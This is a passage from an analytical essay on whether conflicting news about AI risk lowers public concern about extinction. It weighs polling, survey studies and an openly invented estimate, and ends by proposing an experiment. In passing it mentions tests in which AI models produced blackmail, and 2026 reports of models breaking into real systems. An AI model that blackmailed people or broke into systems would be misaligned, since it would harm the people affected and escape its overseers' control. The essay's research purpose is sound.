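The AI study closest to this subject used headlines that differ without contradicting each other. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

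Critics of extinction warnings have often feared that they take attention that present harms deserve, but these experiments suggest that people can worry about both. That counts against one version of the hypothesis, in which readers treat "AI could end humanity" and "researchers worry more about misinformation" as rival claims and reject one. But no participant had to reconcile two reports about the same danger, so the experiments don't show what readers conclude when they see an extinction warning in one headline and a dismissal of that risk in the next.

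### What carries over to AI

A consensus message about AI risk would have much less expert agreement to report. A second version of the message in the climate experiment added that 88% of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis. This had no further effect on belief, worry or support for action. One possible reason is that people had already guessed the figure was 84%. The paper also suggests that 88% agreement may not be high enough to persuade people.

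AI researchers don't reach 88% on anything comparable in Field's survey or in those by AI Impacts. An honest message could use any figure from those surveys, and its effect would depend on what readers already believed. Readers who thought hardly any researchers took extinction seriously would find more concern than they expected, while those who thought nearly all researchers expected it would find less.

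The health results probably apply best to confusion, since conflicting headlines can puzzle readers whether or not they are about food. They apply least well to behaviour, because health news usually includes advice and the experiments measure whether people intend to follow it, while news about AI risk seldom includes any. Carpenter and colleagues note that conflicting information can leave people unable to decide, so that they do nothing, but most people were already doing nothing about AI.

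The effect of distrust is also easier to predict in health than in AI safety. Doctors and health agencies nearly all recommend vaccines and vegetables, so a person who stops trusting them becomes less likely to take precautions. Some AI experts warn of catastrophe, including some who build the systems, while others say it won't happen. It is therefore less clear whether a reader who stops trusting all of them will worry more or less.

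## How much public doubt conflicting reports can explain

The hypothesis assumes widespread public doubt about AI risk. Most of the polling comes from the United States, where the public is worried about AI and, on some measures, growing more worried. Doubt shows up mainly when pollsters ask about extinction.

### How worried Americans are

According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of American adults believe AI does more harm than good, 9% believe it does more good than harm, and 52% think it does equal amounts of each. The 39% is up from 31% in 2025 but was 40% in 2023. One reporter could truthfully write that negative views of AI rose sharply in the past year, and another that they have barely changed since 2023. Among adults under 30, the share clearly rose, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Since the overall figure barely changed, the share among older adults must have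 fallen.

The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the figures with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Of these, 46% expected the effects of AI on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive. Three-quarters wanted AI to be "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated, and 38% picked "skeptical" from a list of feelings about advances in AI.

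The word "sceptical" can mislead anyone writing about doubt, because someone sceptical about advances in AI may distrust the technology and believe every warning about it. When Gallup describes young adults as more sceptical of AI, it means that they see more harm in it.

The same problem affects a comparison between the public and scientists. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, sorted them by how they see AI's risks and benefits, and compared them with respondents to a survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

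| Group | Public | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 25.3% | 9.5% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 21.2% | 40.9% |
| Positive | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| Ambiguous | 45.9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | 3.1% | 0.2% |

In this line of research, "sceptical" normally means seeing high risks and low benefits. A headline saying that the public is far more sceptical than scientists would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the public doubts the danger. If Bao and colleagues use the word in the usual way, the sceptical and ambivalent groups both see high risks, and together they make up 46.5% of the public and 50.4% of the scientists. The two populations would then be about equally likely to see high risks, and would differ mostly over whether AI also brings benefits.

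In Pew Research Center's surveys, the public was also more worried than experts on two questions about AI. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts, and 24% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 76% of experts. Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of them about business and applications, so they are a broader group than AI safety researchers.

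Relatively few Americans think AI is overblown. Yam told Wiblin that 21% of the public thought AI was being made a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought it was being described about right, and 36% thought it was being made a smaller deal than it is. Some of the 21% may think that companies exaggerate what their products can do, rather than that researchers exaggerate the danger.

Public concern about AI has not fallen since 2023, even though reports about AI safety have multiplied and had more opportunities to conflict. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that conflicting reports reduce concern, because worries about jobs or deepfakes could have raised concern by more than the reports lowered it.

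### Extinction is where the doubt is

YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 45% were concerned (18% very, 27% somewhat), 38% were not (22% not very, 16% not at all), and 18% were not sure. By comparison, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes.

The 38% is the closest these polls come to measuring disbelief in catastrophe, but it measures concern, which depends on both how likely people think an event is and how much they dwell on it. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be very concerned or not concerned at all. The poll also came before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, so the figures may have changed.

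Whether people see AI risk as a priority is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from surveys about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". In a first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a second survey, with new respondents, 31.2% disagreed, and this time the researchers asked people to explain their answers.

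### What people who disagreed said

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted respondents' explanations for disagreeing into themes, and one explanation could count under several. The last column converts each figure into a share of everyone surveyed.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
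| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 2% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The most common objection was to ranking AI alongside other major risks. Many respondents thought it absurd to put AI beside nuclear war, and others said climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people raised other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Rethink Priorities points out that someone who objects to the comparison might still support action on AI. Some respondents who ruled out extinction also wanted AI monitored for other harms, and some who mentioned benefits thought it needed controls.

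Rethink Priorities expected the "not yet" answers to surprise some readers who worry about AI safety. Respondents often wrote as if AI's present limits settled the matter, without saying that it would stay limited or that there would be time to react. One cited Siri's trouble with dictating text messages as a sign that the danger was far off. Another, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, noted that it had not done so 39 years later.

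None of the reported themes is disagreement among experts. Rethink Priorities gave AI's lack of a physical form its own code although only two people mentioned it, so a theme like "experts can't agree" would probably have been reported if many people had raised it. Those two people were 0.6% of those who disagreed, so about 330 people disagreed. If none of them mentioned expert disagreement, probably fewer than 1% of such people would bring it up unprompted.

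The closest comment came from a respondent who rejected "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis". That person seems to have thought there was no science on the danger, not that scientists disagreed about it.

### Why stated reasons can miss the cause

People don't always know why they believe something, and they may answer a survey with a reason that sounds sensible. Someone could lose interest in AI safety after reading two conflicting headlines, then months later sincerely explain that climate change is more urgent, without mentioning the headlines.

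The wording also pushed people towards certain answers. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which prompted respondents to compare AI with them. "Other priorities" might have ranked lower if the statement had mentioned only AI.

Open-ended questions miss many beliefs, even ones people know they hold. Only 8.8% of those who disagreed wrote that AI would stay under human control. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 2,519 adults were asked directly about a similar idea in October 2025, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". The two figures cover different people and different questions, and the second is about present systems. But a belief can be widespread without many people volunteering it, and this could be true of the belief that experts are divided.

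A bigger gap in the evidence is that Rethink Priorities did not analyse comments from people who neither agreed nor disagreed or who answered "don't know", about 15% of respondents in its first survey. Someone who thinks the experts can't make up their minds might well choose one of those answers. The researchers say that comments from this group typically expressed uncertainty or ambivalence, and give the example of a person who didn't feel knowledgeable enough. So the reasons they analysed came from people who were sure enough to say no, but conflicting reports may do more to make people unsure. It would be worth asking why 18% of people told YouGov they weren't sure about extinction.

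The study also predates RAND's final results on biological weapons, the "5% chance of extinction" headlines and the blackmail tests. Respondents in 2023 had therefore seen fewer reports that could conflict.

More recent work puts forward other reasons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They blame psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and nothing in the message connects the danger to their own lives. Eom and colleagues' survey fits the last of these. In it, 48.6% put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, but only 24.1% put the risk to themselves there. (The report's summary calls those categories "very or extremely risky", while its table calls them "mostly"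 and "very" risky, so a reporter who trusted the summary would overstate the result.)

### Rival explanations

Competing priorities are the best-supported explanation for why people reject the statement on extinction. A voter can accept every finding in AI safety and still put the climate or the cost of housing first. Clearer reporting of the conditions under which each finding holds would not change those priorities.

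Beliefs about what AI can do probably matter as well, since people who expect little progress have little reason to fear an AI that outwits humanity. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better and 37% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research the figures were 26% and 28%, and for running a business, 12% and 14%. The differences were larger for driving (14% and 22%) and surgery (14% and 21%), but overall Americans seem to expect AI to be only a little better in 2036 than in 2026.

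These beliefs can change, and the 2026 break-ins are evidence against the idea that AI does only what people tell it to. Rethink Priorities thinks answering such misconceptions might raise support for AI safety, but is unsure whether they are too deeply held. Trippenbach and colleagues' point about growth would explain the low expectations for 2036, though people might also reasonably expect little because they have seen other promised technologies arrive late.

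Distrust of companies could lead people to dismiss extinction warnings as marketing, since several of the loudest warnings come from people who sell AI. Gallup's published results don't test that, but in them distrust seems to go with more worry about AI in general. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in the same year that the share seeing more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. These group averages can't show that the same individuals moved on both questions, but they make it hard to argue that distrust of companies keeps general concern down.

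### What people think of AI scientists

Americans also view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports national surveys in which Americans rated scientists on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favourable. In February 2025, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. On whether their work avoids unintended consequences, which the researchers treat as part of prudence, AI scientists scored 2.33 and scientists in general 2.85.

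The abstract attributes AI scientists' poor ratings to the item on unintended consequences. They did score lowest on that item, but in 2025 they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points, compared with 0.52 on unintended consequences).

The ratings don't show that most people distrust AI scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists’ Credibility Slips* reports that in 2024, 28% of Americans agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general. But Walter and colleagues' average for that year was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint, so many of the other 72% must have had no view either way.

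A low score for prudence is also an odd kind of doubt, because someone who thinks AI scientists create new problems already believes that AI is risky. We can't tell from the survey whether that person would ignore a warning from the same scientists or take it as a confession.

Walter and colleagues tested how well people's choice of news outlets and their political ideology together predict their opinion of scientists. In 2025, the two accounted for about 38% of the variation for scientists in general but under 7% for AI scientists, down from about 17% in 2024. If news coverage were the main source of distrust, and some kinds of outlet were much worse than others, the figure for AI scientists ought to be higher.

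The figure could be low even if conflicting reports do harm, for two reasons. Such reports might be equally common in every kind of outlet, in which case the choice of outlet would predict nothing. The researchers also measured media habits in March 2023, nearly two years before the last ratings, so the data may have been out of date. That is probably not the main reason for the low figure, because the same data predicted opinions of scientists in general slightly better in 2025 than in 2024.

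### When readers are right that experts disagree

Some people may doubt AI risk because they know that experts really disagree. After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. A reader who becomes less sure that AI is dangerous after hearing this has understood the situation correctly.

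Experts disagree widely about extinction, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a survey found that people who think experts are divided worry less about extinction, careless headlines could be the cause, but accurate reports of a real dispute would produce the same pattern. Support for the hypothesis would have to come from readers seeing more disagreement than there is because reports leave out the conditions attached to findings. The real disagreement about extinction is so wide that there may not be much room for readers to overestimate it.

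Conflicting reports can explain more of the public's doubt about narrower subjects. For example, experts who know the details of the blackmail tests mostly accept that models produced blackmail in them, but argue about what it means. A reader who thinks these experts dispute whether it happened believes in a disagreement that hardly exists.

### The five steps as shares

The table uses invented percentages to turn the five steps of the hypothesis into a rough estimate of how many people conflicting reports could affect. Each row gives a share of the people remaining from the row above.

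| Step | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a finding without its conditions | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Another report seems to contradict it | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Sees that report as well | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Concludes that experts disagree or don't know | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Becomes less concerned as a result | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Adults affected, per 1,000** | **0.6** | **10** | **104** |

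For the middle column, the calculation is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.010

In YouGov's poll, 380 in every 1,000 adults were not very concerned or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race. Ten people are less than 3% of that group. The high guesses give 104 people, or about 27%, which would be a serious effect. Both percentages are too high even if the assumed shares are right, because they count everyone who became less concerned as unconcerned, and some would only have gone from "very" to "somewhat" concerned.

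For conflicting reports to explain half of the 380, the five shares would have to average about 72%, since 0.72 to the fifth power is roughly 0.19. That seems too high for at least the third step, because newspapers rarely report that a medical finding has not held up.

Two further adjustments reduce the estimate. First, some people respond to conflicting reports by worrying more, which partly offsets those who worry less. In the middle column, about 50 adults per 1,000 reach the last step. If 20% of them become less concerned and 15% become more concerned, the difference is 2.5 people per 1,000. Second, some of those who conclude that experts disagree would have concluded the same from accurate reports. If half would have, the figure falls to 1.25 per 1,000.

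The effect could be larger than the table suggests, because the table is based on each person seeing one pair of reports. A regular reader may see dozens over several years, and general irritation with experts could build up. Higher guesses for the third and fourth steps would partly account for this.

Depending on the made-up inputs, the result ranges from less than one person in 1,000 to more than 100 in 1,000. Evidence from outside the table favours the lower half of that range. Expert disagreement was not a theme in the reasons people gave, and in the climate experiment across 27 countries, people's worry moved only about a tenth as far as their estimate of scientific agreement. A reasonable guess is that apparent contradictions account for a few per cent of the public's lack of concern about extinction, and for almost none of the low priority the public gives it. Their effect on trust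 is harder to guess, because conflicting reports lower people's opinion of the sources, and AI scientists' ratings are already low.

### Measuring the missing shares

For AI, all five shares are still guesses. The evidence on the first two comes from health research and a handful of AI stories, and the evidence on the third comes from newspaper coverage of medicine. The polls don't provide the missing estimates. None of YouGov's 30 published questions, for instance, covers how divided people think AI experts are.

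Because the shares are multiplied together, the most useful ones to measure are those with the widest range of guesses. The guesses differ by a factor of six for the third step, four for the fifth, and two or less for the others.

Measuring the first three shares requires observation. Researchers could collect every AI safety finding that reached the news over several months, compare each story with its paper as the British press-release team did, and mark the pairs of stories that conflict only because they omit the studies' conditions. With permission, they could also record which news stories and social media posts a few thousand volunteers opened in the same period. That would show how many people opened both stories in a pair, without relying on their memory.

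The last two need an experiment. Researchers could build on the comparison of RAND's two titles, with and without their dates and models, and assign adults at random to one of four groups:

1. People who read two compatible findings with their conditions removed, such as "chatbots did not help novices in the laboratory" and "AI models outperform virologists".
2. People who read the same two findings with the models, tasks and comparisons restored.
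3. People who read only one of the two.
4. People who read an accurate account of a real dispute, such as the forecasts of 0.12% and 20%.

All participants would then say how divided they think experts are, how likely an AI catastrophe is, how high a priority preventing it should be, and how much they trust the people who warn of it. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the missing conditions. The third group would show whether a second report makes any difference, and the fourth whether real disagreement has a larger effect than apparent disagreement. Different participants should see different pairs of findings, including some about blackmail and surveys, so that the result doesn't depend on one topic. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within hours can't explain much public doubt.

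The experiment would have to be big. If the difference in concern between two groups is *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect as small as the climate message's effect on worry, where *d* was 0.05, would take about 6,300 people per group, or 25,000 in all. Detecting a *d* of 0.1 would take about 1,600 per group. The smaller experiments on conflicting information typically have a few hundred people, so they would most likely produce a null result for effects this small.
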